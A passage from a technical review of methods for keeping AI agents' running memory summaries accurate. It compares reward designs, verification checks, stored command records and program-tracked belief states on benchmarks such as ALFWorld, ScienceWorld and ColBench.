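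Torne and colleagues compared the summaries with a memory that simply listed all past instructions, and the list worked significantly worse. In human demonstrations, "pick up bowl" usually appears once before the next instruction. A robot that keeps dropping the bowl gets a list with "pick up bowl" three times in a row, a pattern that rarely appears in its training data. The summary instead stays the same until the robot has the bowl.

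Xu, Li and Ye (2026), in *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, made their training examples by giving a vision-language model one frame of a demonstration video and the complete list of skills in that video, with start and end times. The model then wrote what the robot had done so far and what it would do next. In simulated package sorting, the resulting memory raised the average share of completed stages from 41.7% to 63.9%. In 20 trials with a real robot that had to put a block on a plate, the gain was only about 4 points. They report no check of whether the example memories were accurate.

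This method has the same weakness as the BBC summaries. The annotating model knows from the list when each skill ended, but the robot has only its camera image and its previous memory. If the gripper hides the block, the image may look the same whether or not the robot is holding it. In a set of successful demonstrations, the correct memory after such an image is nearly always that the robot picked up the block, so the robot will learn to write that. In the real test it picked up the block in only 55% of trials, so if it could never see the difference, its memory would be wrong in the other 45%.

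The success labels in MEM don't solve this, because they too are available only during training. But images often show whether a grasp has worked. Xu and colleagues report that their robot could note that it had not secured an object, reopen its gripper and try again. They add that doing this reliably will require training data that includes labelled failures, such as collisions and missed grasps, and the actions that corrected them.

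## Rewarding accurate summaries in reinforcement learning

Behaviour cloning needs correct example summaries, and these are scarce for runs that go wrong. Reinforcement learning doesn't need them. The agent attempts tasks and writes its own summaries along the way, and training makes the outputs that led to high rewards more likely. However, most systems reward only the task's result, which is a weak way to teach accuracy.

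### One reward for a whole run

In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer several questions in one task by searching Wikipedia. At each turn, the agent wrote an "internal state" that mixed notes with reasoning, and the software deleted everything older. The reward depended only on how many final answers exactly matched the correct ones. After training on two questions at a time, the agent answered an average of 1.97 questions correctly on tasks with 16 questions, compared with 0.57 for an untrained model twice its size that kept the full history.

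The agent can earn this reward with false notes. Lidayan and colleagues trained their own version of MEM1 and printed one of its internal states from a question about whether *Sign of the Pagan* or *Spawn of the North* had the older director. The agent wrote that the films came out in 1935 and 1934, and concluded that the director of *Sign of the Pagan* was older. The real dates are 1954 and 1938, and release dates don't show a director's age anyway. But the conclusion is correct, since Douglas Sirk, who directed *Sign of the Pagan*, was born in 1897, and Henry Hathaway, who directed *Spawn of the North*, was born in 1898.

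An ABBEL agent trained on task success and a penalty for long summaries made a similar mistake. It had to find out whether the building at 200 West Street was taller than the one at 888 7th Avenue. In its summary, the agent wrote the first address as 110 West 7th Street and recorded that building as the taller one. The answer to the original question is also yes, so the wrong address may not have reduced the agent's reward.

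Even when an error does cause a failure, the reward doesn't show which summary caused it. ABBEL uses GRPO, an algorithm that has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each run's reward with the group's average. The difference, after scaling, is called the advantage, and it is the same for every token in the run. If a 20-step run does better than average, training reinforces all 20 summaries, including any that contain a false memory. If the run does worse, training discourages even its accurate summaries.

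Runs with false summaries should still succeed less often, but it takes many runs to see this. Suppose a certain false statement lowers the chance of success from 60% to 50%. Results vary so much between runs that it would take about 200 runs with the statement and 200 without it to see the difference clearly. A harmless invention, such as "Fridge 1 is empty" in a run where the agent opens the fridge anyway, would never show up in the success rate.

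*Memory-R1* (2025) avoids part of this problem by rewarding each memory edit based on whether another model then answers a question correctly. This makes it clearer which edit mattered, but a false edit still earns the reward if the answer is right.

Rewarding only the result can be enough when summary updates are simple. On the 16-question tasks, most updates only add an answer to a list. ABBEL agents trained without a reward for accurate summaries got 3.44 answers right on these tasks, compared with 3.63 for agents with the full history, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in a game where each update takes some reasoning, summary agents trained this way did clearly worse than full-history agents.

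### Belief grading

Lidayan and colleagues' remedy is belief grading, which gives each summary a reward for its content:

1. The agent completes a run as usual.
2. For each summary in the run, the model receives the same input again (the instructions, old summary, last action and new observation) and writes another version.
3. A grader scores both versions.
4. Training makes the better version more likely and the worse one less likely.
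5. If a summary in the run gets a low enough grade, the grader skips the rest of the run, because later summaries may be wrong only because they started from a wrong one.

Training adds these updates to the usual ones from the task reward. If the two versions get grades of 1 and 0, their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. If the grades are equal, both advantages are zero and the pair adds no update. Rare errors are therefore slow to remove. If 1% of summaries contain an invented fact and the grader always catches it, only about 2% of pairs will have one good and one bad version.

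Step 5 is fair to the later summaries, but it gives the model little practice at correcting a summary that is already wrong. In the earlier toy model, belief grading should mainly lower p, the rate of new errors, and do less to raise r, the rate of correction.

The grader can be exact if a program can work out what the summary should contain. Lidayan and colleagues used such a program for Combination Lock, the game with three different digits described earlier. The program uses all the feedback so far to list the possible digits for each position. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, converts the summary into the same format, and the grade is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 otherwise.

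After the guess of 0, 1, 2 in the earlier example, the correct lists allow 3–9 in position 1, and 0 or 3–9 in positions 2 and 3. The agent's summary allowed 1 or 2 in position 1, so its grade would be 0. But the lists don't record that 0 must be somewhere in the code, so a summary that left this out could still get a 1.

An exact grader can also reward useful inferences. In one example from late in training, the old summary listed 2 as being in the code but not in position 3. The agent then learned that 2 was not in position 1 either, and correctly wrote that it must be in position 2.

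### Grading by reconstruction

For most tasks, no program can compute the correct summary. Lidayan and colleagues' general grader instead measures how well the model can reconstruct the latest observation from the new summary, given the old summary and the last action. The grade is the log probability of the observation's words. By Bayes' rule, ranking versions of a summary by this grade is the same as ranking them by:

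score = log P(summary | old summary, action, observation) − log P(summary | old summary, action)

The first term is the log probability of the summary when the model has the observation, and the second is its log probability without it. The score is therefore high when the observation makes the summary much more likely. Here are three cases with made-up probabilities, treating each summary as a single statement:

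| Case | Action and observation | Summary | Probability with the observation | Probability without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported surprise | "activate stove": the stove appears broken. | "The stove is broken." | 0.6 | 0.01 | ln 60 ≈ +4.1 |
| Plausible inferred effect | "activate sink": the sink is now activated. | "The pot is full of water." | 0.6 | 0.5 | ln 1.2 ≈ +0.2 |
| Contradiction | "open cabinet 2": there is only a bowl inside. | "Mug 1 is in cabinet 2." | 0.01 | 0.1 | ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3 |

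The score strongly rewards new information and penalises a contradiction, but it barely penalises a plausible invention. In this example, the statement about the pot even earns a small positive score.

The grader is even more lenient when a summary contains several statements, because it scores each statement given the ones before it and adds up the scores. Suppose the summary is "The sink is on. The pot is full of water." The first sentence already contains everything in the observation, so the observation makes the second sentence no more or less likely, and the second sentence scores about zero. A false statement that the agent searched cabinet 3 would also score about zero, because the observation is unrelated to cabinet 3.

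Anyone reusing the method should also check one line of the published pseudocode. It returns the larger of the score and −0.9, although the comment beside it describes a cap. The score is a sum over all the words of an observation, so it will nearly always be below −0.9, and nearly every summary would get the same grade of −0.9. Returning the smaller value would give the intended cap.

### Results of belief grading

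Lidayan and colleagues tested the exact grader in Combination Lock. They trained agents with ten digits and up to 12 guesses, then tested them with 16 letters and up to 16 guesses. They measured regret, the average number of wrong guesses per game.

The reconstruction grader was tested in ColBench, where the agent gets a vague request for a Python function, asks a simulated user up to ten questions, and then writes the code. The main measure is the share of hidden tests the code passes.

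| Measure | Full history | Summary, no grading | Summary, belief grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Combination Lock, Qwen2.5-7B** | | | |
| Regret (lower is better) | 9.7 ± 0.2 | 10.8 ± 0.1 | 9.0 ± 0.4 |
| Peak tokens | 2,050 | 1,050 | 800 |
| **Combination Lock, Qwen2.5-14B** | | | |
| Regret (lower is better) | 8.3 ± 0.1 | 9.8 ± 0.3 | 8.3 ± 0.1 |
| Peak tokens | 1,360 | 910 | 740 |
| **ColBench, Qwen2.5-7B** | | | |
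| Test pass rate | 0.519 ± 0.019 | 0.455 ± 0.017 | 0.479 ± 0.009 |
| Tasks with all tests passed | 0.393 ± 0.021 | 0.314 ± 0.016 | 0.356 ± 0.011 |
| Peak tokens | 1,408 | 420 | 601 |

The Combination Lock figures are averages over three training runs with different random seeds, and the ColBench figures are averages over five. The ± values are standard errors. Peak tokens is the longest input and output the model handles at any step, a measure of memory use.

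In Combination Lock, grading clearly helped both models and shortened their summaries. The 7B agent's lead over full history (9.0 against 9.7) could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that a summary can be about as useful as the full history if training rewards its accuracy.

The ColBench result is weaker. The gain in test pass rate, from 0.455 to 0.479, is only a little larger than its standard error. The gain in fully solved tasks is more convincing. The graded agents also needed only 50 training steps instead of 100. In Lidayan and colleagues' table, grading cut the gap with full history from 12% to 8% for test pass rate and from 20% to 9% for fully solved tasks. They write that the gap fell from 21% to 8%, which seems to mix the two measures.

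The graded ColBench agents wrote longer summaries and used 43% more memory than the ungraded ones. One would expect this from a score that rewards new information, and it suggests that grading helped mainly by reducing omissions. Lidayan and colleagues did not count invented facts in either experiment.

### Belief errors during training

An agent that loses track of the truth can also learn the wrong lesson about its earlier actions. Zou and colleagues, who described belief traps, analysed this for algorithms such as PPO, which keep a running estimate of how well a run is going. When the estimate falls, actions shortly before the fall get some of the blame. Suppose an agent asks a good question, falls into a belief trap Δ steps later and then makes no progress for L steps. If the estimate falls by an average of d at each of those steps, the good question gets negative credit on average when:

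d × L > Δ

With Δ = 2 and L = 40, an average fall of just over 0.05 per step is enough for training to discourage the good question.

The proposed remedy, T³, ends a training episode when the agent seems to be stuck. In a number-guessing game similar to Mastermind, a program lists the numbers that fit all the feedback so far and ends the episode if the agent guesses any other number. With GRPO, T³ raised the share of games solved from 61% to 91%. With two other algorithms, the share was already above 90% and rose by 2 to 4 percentage points.

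Part of the benefit may come from shorter runs. On a circuit-identification task, ending runs at random with a 10% chance per step raised accuracy from 62% to 69%, while the T³ rule raised it to 78%. The guessing-game rule also misses some false memories. After R1's error in Mastermind, both codes left in its summary still fit all the real feedback, so neither guess would have ended the run.

T³ keeps bad stretches out of training but doesn't reward the agent for accurate beliefs. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) added such a reward in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, after finding that training on task success alone raised agents' scores but barely improved their belief updates. In one test, an agent diagnosed patients by asking them questions. Training made it better at diagnosis but less reliant on the patients' answers. When the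 researchers replaced every answer with "Unknown", accuracy fell from 41% to 31% before training, but only from 61% to 56% after it.

The new method, AREW, marks each belief update +1 if the agent's confidence in the correct answer rose and −1 if it fell. It then shifts credit within the run from updates marked −1 to those marked +1, and from uninformative questions to informative ones. In one version of a task about inferring a user's preferences, the score rose from 18 to 32 with marks for questions only, and to 80 with marks for belief updates as well. In a hard troubleshooting task, it rose from 21 to 36 with marks for questions only, and to 42 with both.

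The marks for belief updates depend on whether a belief is true, not on whether the agent has observed evidence for it. They would therefore discourage guesses about where a mug is, which are usually wrong, but encourage an unsupported claim like "The pot is full of water", which is usually right.

### Rewards for supported statements

*TRUSTMEM* (Yang, Paul and colleagues, 2026) directly rewards an agent for writing notes that the source text supports. The agent reads long texts in pieces and edits its stored notes after each one. A second model, which stays fixed during training, compares the notes before and after the edit with the new piece of text. It scores the edit from 0 to 1 based on whether the edit kept the important new information, preserved valid old notes and added only supported statements.

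This score has a weight of 0.1 in the total reward, compared with 1 for task performance. The researchers also use it to rank eight possible edits of the same notes, and they train the agent to prefer the best edit to the worst if their scores differ enough. The complete method reached an average task score of 66.3. The average was 58.7 without the second model's score in the reward. It was 60.3 with the score but without the ranking.

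GPT-4o-mini found a major unsupported addition in only 0.01% of the trained agent's edits, half the rate of the best competing system, so these errors were very rare in both. Important omissions were more common, affecting 8% of the trained agent's edits. The researchers don't report error rates for a version trained without the second model, so it is unclear how much the second model's score reduced invented facts.

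Plausible additions may also have gone unnoticed. In one example of accurate notes, the text describes RAAF Base Edinburgh as 25 km north of Adelaide, and the agent's note adds that the base is near Edinburgh, South Australia, a place the printed text doesn't mention. The second model also counts the old notes as evidence, so it can't detect an invented fact that is already in them.

In *All-in-One Memory*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) link every note to the passage it came from. They first train a grader with a rule that rewards notes whose passages contain evidence the agent still needs. By itself, this rule would also reward a note that misquotes the right passage. They then train the grader to prefer the scores of a reasoning model that has read the whole run and can judge what the notes say.

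Training needs to reward useful content as well as supported statements. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) gave small models +1 for each reasoning sentence that was faithful to the source and −1 for each that wasn't. The models learned to write sentences that were correct but added nothing, so the method also needed a penalty for repetition. *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025) has the opposite weakness. Its reward for memory content measures how many more of the needed facts the memory contains after each update, and an invented fact doesn't lower that number.

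In *SUMONE*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) combine the two aims in a different kind of reconstruction. They hide half of an agent's old history, and a separate model tries to fill the gaps using the summary. A judge then gives two scores from 0 to 1. Recall is the share of the hidden text that the model recovered, and precision is the share of its reconstruction that the hidden text supports. The reward is the sum of the two scores, minus a small penalty for length.

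Suppose the hidden text is "The sink is now activated", but according to the summary, the sink is on and the pot is full of water. If the model reconstructs both statements, recall is 1, but the invented fact about the pot lowers precision from 1 to 0.5. ABBEL's reconstruction grader would hardly penalise this invention. However, the precision penalty applies only if the invented fact appears in the reconstruction, and the model filling the gaps may add its own inventions.

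Zhang and colleagues compared the reconstruction reward with one from a model that judged the overall quality of each summary. On a web-search benchmark, an agent using the summaries scored 0.48 with the reconstruction reward and 0.41 with the quality reward. On a software benchmark, it fixed 59% of problems with the reconstruction reward and 54% with the quality reward. With the full history, it scored 0.52 and fixed 63% of problems. The reconstruction reward produced more useful summaries, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many invented facts the summaries contained.

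## Checking summaries and replacing them with stored records

Even a well-trained model will sometimes write something false in its summary, such as that a dirty tomato is clean. Developers can catch some of these errors by checking each new summary before the agent acts on it. They can also give the model less to rewrite by storing commands and observations word for word or by having ordinary code track the facts.

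### Comparing the result with an expectation

Wang, Leong and colleagues designed Estimate-Verify-Update (EVU) for agents that hold on to what they expected to happen. At each step, the model writes three short texts before it chooses a command. With B for the running summary, the formulas are:

Eₜ ~ π( · | Bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Vₜ ~ π( · | Bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ, Eₜ)

Bₜ ~ π( · | Bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ, Eₜ, Vₜ)

The estimate E describes what the last command should have done. The verification V compares E with the observation, and the model then writes the new summary B. After the failed cleaning command in the tomato run, E might be "tomato 1 should now be clean", V might be "nothing happened, so the command failed", and B might be "holding tomato 1; the attempt to clean it changed nothing".

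Wang, Leong and colleagues describe the estimate as a prediction that the model makes before it processes the observation. But the first formula includes the observation, oₜ, as an input, and the published prompts also show it to the model first. The model then explains in a sentence or two what it expected, what it saw and whether the two agree, so it can adjust its "expectation" to fit the result.

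The researchers' measurements suggest that the estimate draws on the observation. In their earlier probe of ordinary agents, the lean towards the wrong answer was strongest after the command and before the observation. When they probed EVU agents, writing the estimate moved the agents towards the truth, which would be unlikely if they had written it without seeing the result. To get a real prediction, one could have the model write it next to the command, before the environment replies.

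EVU raised success rates for every agent the researchers tried. These are some of the results on unseen tasks:

| Agent | ALFWorld success (%) | ScienceWorld success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted with ReAct | 47.6 → 49.8 | 57.8 → 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, behaviour cloning | 50.7 → 56.7 | 13.7 → 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained with GRPO | 70.8 → 79.1 | 52.8 → 70.8 |

DeepSeek's gain in ALFWorld is about three of the 134 tasks and could easily be due to chance. The GRPO agent's gain in ScienceWorld is 29 of 161 tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

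However, much of that gain may come from replacing the full history with a summary rather than from the check. An EVU agent works from its summary and a list of past commands, while the ordinary agent reads the full history. Wang, Leong and colleagues also tested MEM1, which keeps a summary but has no separate verification step, and it scored 64.9% on the same ScienceWorld tasks. If they trained it in the same way, about 12 of the 18 points came from the summary and about 6 from EVU. Six points is only ten tasks, so the benefit of the check is uncertain.

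The structure of the check seems to matter more than the extra text it makes the agent write. When DeepSeek instead reflected several times per step, it wrote more than the EVU agent but completed 46.3% of ALFWorld tasks, slightly fewer than with ReAct alone. The EVU agent also did better than one that repeated the observation before updating its summary.

These figures are all task scores. The researchers did not count invented facts in the summaries, so the agents may have improved for other reasons, such as better planning. The ScienceWorld tests also left out seven types of task with long solutions, including boiling and freezing, although in ALFWorld EVU's relative advantage grew with the number of subgoals in a task.

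EVU is least useful against errors about things the latest observation doesn't cover. If the summary wrongly lists cabinet 3 as searched, an observation at the sink won't contradict it. An inferred effect can also pass the check. After "activate sink", the model may expect water in the pot. The observation "The sink is now activated" is consistent with that, so the model may conclude that the result was as expected and write that the pot is full, although the observation doesn't show whether it is.

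### Checking claims one at a time

A textual entailment check handles the sink example better because it has three possible answers. It decides whether one text supports another, contradicts it, or does neither. "The sink is now activated" neither supports nor contradicts "The pot is full of water", so the claim about the pot counts as unsupported.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Summarization*, use textual entailment in ProMem, a system that turns long conversations into memory entries. It checks each entry as follows:

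1. A program finds the turn of the conversation that is most relevant to the entry.
2. A small entailment model compares the two. If the turn supports the entry, the entry stays.
3. If not, a language model splits the entry into single claims, and the entailment model compares each claim with the same turn.
4. A language model corrects or drops each claim that is still unsupported.
5. The system puts the remaining claims back together.

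Suppose the entry is "Picked up clean mug 1 from cabinet 2" and the observation is "You pick up the mug 1 from the cabinet 2." The entry fails if it is checked as a whole, because no observation has described the mug as clean. Checking each claim separately keeps the other two, that the agent picked up mug 1 and that the mug came from cabinet 2.

Yang and colleagues tested ProMem with and without this check on HaluMem, a benchmark of memory built from conversations:

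| Measure (%) | With the check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of memory entries | 94.68 | 93.43 |
| Required facts captured | 81.37 | 80.84 |
| Questions answered correctly | 63.43 | 60.35 |
| Answers with a hallucination | 17.43 | 21.40 |
| Answers missing information | 19.14 | 18.25 |

The check reduced the share of entries with errors from 6.57% to 5.32%, about a fifth. It flagged 8.4% of the entries that GPT-4o-mini wrote, more than the share that were wrong without it, so some of the flags were probably false alarms. It had a larger effect on answers, reducing hallucinated answers by about four per hundred.

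A separate check for omissions had a larger effect on the memory. The system lists the main events of the conversation and adds any that have no close match in memory. Without this step, the share of required facts in memory fell from 81.37% to 69.48%.

The results also depend on the models used. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the memory and answered the questions, 82.3% of ProMem's entries were accurate, about the same as the 82.6% for Mem0, a simpler memory system.

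ProMem's procedure would need changes before it could check an agent's running summary. For example, the statement "Countertop 1 and cabinet 1 searched, no mug" depends on two observations. If step 1 picks the observation at the cabinet, step 3 compares both claims with it, and the true claim about the countertop looks unsupported. The model may then drop that claim, causing the agent to search the countertop again. It would be better to split the statement first and find the right observation for each claim.

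The program should also look for the latest observation about each object. Otherwise, a stale statement such as "Tomato 1 is on countertop 2" will pass because an old observation supports it. A renamed object can still pass because "kitchen counter" and "countertop" mean the same thing, so the agent also needs a name check like the one described earlier.

Checking also takes time. With GPT-4o-mini, ProMem needed an average of 4.3 model calls and 21 seconds per conversation session. That delay is acceptable after a conversation has ended, but an agent has to wait for its summary before every command. Checking a summary of one step should be faster, because it is much shorter than a conversation.

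An entailment check works only if a program has kept the original observations. The agent can then also use parts of that record directly.

### Storing commands and observations

Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PABU*, train an agent that writes much less about the past. Instead of a summary, it works from the task description, the latest observation and four other items:

- a short progress label, such as "find the knife"
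- the commands it has tried under that label
- the commands available now
- earlier observations that it has chosen to save

The program calls the model once per step. The model first decides whether to save anything from the latest observation, then writes the progress label, then chooses a command. The program maintains the list of attempted commands by a fixed rule, so the model cannot rewrite it. If the label stays the same, the program adds the last command to the list.

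In a published ALFWorld example, the agent must clean a knife and put it on the dining table. It has just opened cabinet 3 and found only a dish sponge. The saved observations are empty. The list of attempted commands shows that the agent went to drawer 1, then visited and opened cabinets 1, 2 and 3. The model keeps the label "find the knife" and goes to the dining table.

This list does much the same job as STEP-HRL's Checked list, but it is harder to get wrong. It contains "go to drawer 1" but not "open drawer 1", so it leaves open whether the agent has looked inside. A model writing a summary could easily turn "go to drawer 1" into "drawer 1 searched".

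The list doesn't include results, however. If the agent passed a second knife or a useful pan, that information is lost unless the model saved the observation. The saved text also isn't always an exact copy. In Wordle, for example, Jiang and colleagues have the agent save constraints that it derives from the feedback, such as which letters the word can't contain. The agent can make the same reasoning errors when deriving these constraints as when it updates a summary.

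#### How much the design helps

PABU with an 8-billion-parameter model completed 81.0% of tasks across eight environments in the AgentGym test suite. The best earlier agent, ATLAS, completed 65.4%. The difference is 15.6 percentage points, or 23.9% in relative terms, which is the figure Jiang and colleagues give.

Most of the gain came from ScienceWorld, where success rose from 42.0% to 85.5%. Jiang and colleagues had created new training runs for ScienceWorld from the simulator's own solutions, so better training examples may explain part of the difference. In ALFWorld, PABU completed 86.5% of tasks, compared with 84.5% for ATLAS and 88.0% for another trained agent that keeps its full history.

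An ablation with a 1-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld separates the effect of PABU's memory design from that of its training method. An agent with the full history completed 48.5% of tasks after training on ordinary successful runs. Jiang and colleagues changed the training examples so that the target for each wasted step was the next useful command. This raised success by 36 points to 84.5%, still with the full history. Replacing the history with PABU's memory added another 5.5 points, for a total of 90.0%. That second gain could be due to chance, but PABU also halved the number of input tokens.

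They also removed one part of the memory at a time and retrained the same small model:

| What the agent works from | ALFWorld (%) | ScienceWorld (%) | Wordle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete PABU memory | 89.5 | 76.5 | 40.0 |
| No attempted commands | 75.0 | 68.0 | 0.0 |
| No list of available commands | 80.5 | 34.5 | 36.0 |
| No saved observations | 88.0 | 77.0 | 4.0 |

Saved observations made almost no difference in the two main simulators. In ALFWorld, the list of attempted commands was the most useful part, which is encouraging because a program can keep that list without errors. In Wordle, where every guess depends on all the earlier feedback, the agent needed both its guesses and the feedback.

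In *LAMB*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) retested PABU and got the same 86.5% in ALFWorld but only 61.5% in ScienceWorld, possibly because they ran the tests differently. They also found that Gemini 3 Flash completed 97.5% of ALFWorld tasks with its full history and no special training. A strong current model therefore doesn't need a compact memory for tasks this short, and the case for one depends on longer tasks or smaller models.

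LAMB, which scored 92.5% in ALFWorld and 83.5% in ScienceWorld, stores its memory as lists of numbers instead of text. The model never rewrites sentences about the past, so it can't rename an object while rewriting them. But the numbers can still represent something false, and a developer can't read them to check them against the observations.

#### A wrong progress label

The label is the part of PABU's memory that the model still writes freely, and the list of attempted commands depends on it. If the agent changes the label from "find the knife" to "clean the knife" without having picked up a knife, it loses its record of where it has looked, because the list covers only commands tried under the current label. If it later returns to "find the knife", it may search the same cabinets again.

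The agent could learn this mistake from its training data. Jiang and colleagues had another model write the progress labels for ALFWorld, and gave it an example in which the agent puts two books on a bed. The labels for the second book come one step early. The command "open drawer 1" has the label "take the book (2 of 2)", although the agent doesn't take the book until the next command. An agent that learned this pattern would treat the search as finished every time it opened a drawer.

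The label "find the book (2 of 2)" also leaves out which book the agent has already delivered. STEP-HRL's "except mug 1" is safer, as long as the number is kept. The agent was trained only on successful runs, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it may adapt poorly to rare failures.

### Letting code keep the facts

The next step is to let a program maintain the facts as well as the commands. Rozanov and Rei used such a program to grade a model's notes. Kumar and colleagues' system lets the agent query such a program while it works.

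For ALFWorld, the program keeps an entry for each piece of furniture that records whether it is open, whether the agent has searched it and what the agent found there. An entry for each object the agent has seen records its location and whether it is clean, heated or cooled. The program also tracks where the agent is and what it is holding. Hand-written rules update these fields from the observations.

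In the tomato run, the program would have a rule for the message that confirms cleaning. "Nothing happens" doesn't match that rule, so the "clean" field wouldn't change. The agent can send "query searched cabinet 3" and get back "not searched yet". These queries don't use up a step in the environment.

The program also calculates where an undiscovered object might be. If the agent searches a place with probability b(searched) and doesn't find the object, that place drops to zero, and every other place r gets the new probability:

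b′(r) = b(r) / (1 − b(searched))

Here is the calculation for a mug that is equally likely to be in any of five places:

| Place | At the start | Cabinet 1 searched | Cabinet 2 searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet 1 | 1/5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cabinet 2 | 1/5 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Drawer 1 | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Shelf 1 | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Countertop 1 | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

When an object is equally likely to be in any unsearched place, giving the agent probabilities adds little to a list of those places. To test whether probabilities could help, Kumar and colleagues changed ALFWorld so that objects were much more likely to start in some places than in others. With five places, their formula gives starting probabilities of about 50%, 21%, 13%, 9% and 7%. If the two most likely places are empty, the other probabilities rise to 45%, 31% and 24%. Agents given such probabilities finished sooner than agents given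 only the possible places in random order, although both groups completed about the same share of tasks.

#### What the agents gained

Kumar and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. Queries generally helped the two smaller models. Sonnet could already solve most of the tasks, and queries made it only slightly faster.

Part of the benefit came from knowledge that the agent could not have observed. The program starts with the game's rules about where each type of object can appear. In one task, Sonnet had to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can, where the egg already was. Without queries, it ran out of steps searching shelves, cabinets and drawers, including places where the game never puts eggs. With queries, it got a list of valid places, checked the more natural ones first and then found the egg.

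The researchers measured this by removing the location probabilities while keeping the record of observed facts. For Llama and Qwen, the record alone helped in some cases, but adding the probabilities helped more. The tests show that accurate information about the state is useful, but they don't measure how many invented facts the program prevented.

#### Missing rules

A program like this makes mistakes when its rules are incomplete. If the developer forgets the rule for heating, a potato stays "not heated" in the record however often the agent heats it, and the agent may keep trying. This error happens every time, so a developer can find it by testing each command and fix it once, whereas a language model may get the same update right 99 times and wrong the next.

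Like STEP-HRL's Checked list, the rules assume that only the agent moves things. If someone moves the mug to a place the agent has already searched, the agent will eventually rule out all five places, and the formula will divide zero by zero. The program should treat this as a sign that one of its assumptions is wrong and restart the search.

Kumar and colleagues describe their programs as specific to each benchmark and don't propose hand-written rules as a general solution. Writing rules for ALFWorld is practical because the game has few commands and builds its observations from templates. A web page or a workshop would need far more rules.

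### Taking the state away from the model

An agent that can query a program may still ignore the answer and rely on its own reasoning. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) removes that option by having a program outside the model track the probability of every possible state. The model receives only those probabilities and a fixed description of the task. The model never sees the history or writes a summary, so it can't carry a false memory from one step to the next.

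The program updates the probabilities in two steps. It first predicts how the last command may have changed the world, then corrects the prediction with the new observation:

b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) × b̄(s′) / total

T is the probability that command a changes state s into state s′, and Z is the probability of observation o in state s′. The total is the sum of Z × b̄ over all states, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Kumar and colleagues' location update is the special case in which nothing moves and no observation is wrong.

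One of the tests was a standard puzzle with a tiger behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other costs 100. The agent can also pay 1 point to listen, which gives the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent hears the tiger on the left once, the probability that it is there rises from 50% to 85%. Opening the right door would then earn an average of:

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

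If the agent hears the tiger on the left again, the probability that the tiger is there rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97%. The average reward for opening the right-hand door is now +6.7, so listening again was worth the penalty.

GPT-4o chose the safe door in 38 of 40 games when it used the engine. A version that kept its beliefs in a written summary succeeded in 32, the same as a version with no memory. Neither of those two versions ever used the listening action, which carries a penalty. But when Chattopadhayay and Halder ran the engine again for a set of ablations, it succeeded in only 21 of 25 games (84%), so its real advantage may be smaller than the first result suggests.

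The second test was a simulated attack on six computers, each either vulnerable or secure, so there were 64 possible states. The average score was 7.9 for the agent with a written summary, −2.8 for the engine, and −5.4 for the agent without memory, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped too much to show a clear winner. According to the abstract, the study has six comparison methods and ten ablations, but the researchers ran only two of the methods and three of the ablations because of the cost.

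The engine can be wrong too. Chattopadhayay and Halder report that an earlier version of their published algorithm left out the prediction step, which gives wrong probabilities whenever a command changes the world. Their tests were unlikely to reveal the mistake, because listening doesn't move the tiger in the tiger game, and the program treats every command in the simulated attack as leaving the state unchanged. Deliberately removing the step made little difference in the tiger game, with 23 successes in 25 games.

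Events the developer hasn't included are harder to handle. If an observation has zero probability in every state, the program records the problem for a human to review and continues from an arbitrary fallback. If the observation is merely unlikely, the program continues without a warning and may become confident in the wrong state. The researchers prove that the model loses nothing by working from the probabilities alone, but only if T and Z describe the environment correctly.

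The number of states is another obstacle. With ten movable objects and 20 places to put them, a kitchen has 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, possible arrangements. The program would have to approximate the probabilities or, like Kumar and colleagues' version, track only the objects that matter for the task.

### When the observation is wrong

All these methods were tested only on text. In ALFWorld, the game engine stores the location of every object, so observations are reliable. A robot's observations come from a vision model that interprets camera images, so they can be false even before the agent summarizes them.

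REAL, Mi and colleagues' household robot agent, often chose the wrong object because its vision confused similar ones. Suppose such an agent picks up a blue clock and the vision model labels it as white. The summary "Picked up the white clock" agrees with the observation, so an entailment check will pass it. PABU might save the false observation unchanged, and a program with perfect parsing rules would add it to the record.

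EVU could help if the agent's expectation is right and its observation is wrong. For example, a robot puts a mug on a shelf and expects to see it there, but observes an empty shelf. An agent in ALFWorld should trust the observation, but a robot should look again before it changes its summary. Wang, Leong and colleagues used text to keep perception out of their study, and they warn that noisy or ambiguous observations could make the agent's updates unstable.

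Of these designs, only the Belief-State Engine explicitly allows for unreliable observations. Suppose a camera misses a mug 15% of the time but never reports one that isn't there. In the example with five places, a search that finds nothing should multiply that place's probability by 0.15 instead of setting it to zero. After one failed search in each of two places, those places have 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 each before rescaling, and the other three still have 0.2 each. Dividing by the total of 0.66 gives about 4.5% for each searched place and 30% for each of the others.

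The agent still goes to the unsearched places first. If it finds nothing in any of the five, all the probabilities are equal again and it can start a second round of searching. With Kumar and colleagues' rule, every place would now have a probability of zero.

The developer has to know how often the camera is wrong, though, and whether its errors are independent. If a bowl hides the mug, a second image from the same position will probably miss it too. A program that treats the two images as independent evidence would multiply by 0.15 twice and greatly underestimate the probability that the mug is there. The robot should move and take the second image from another side.

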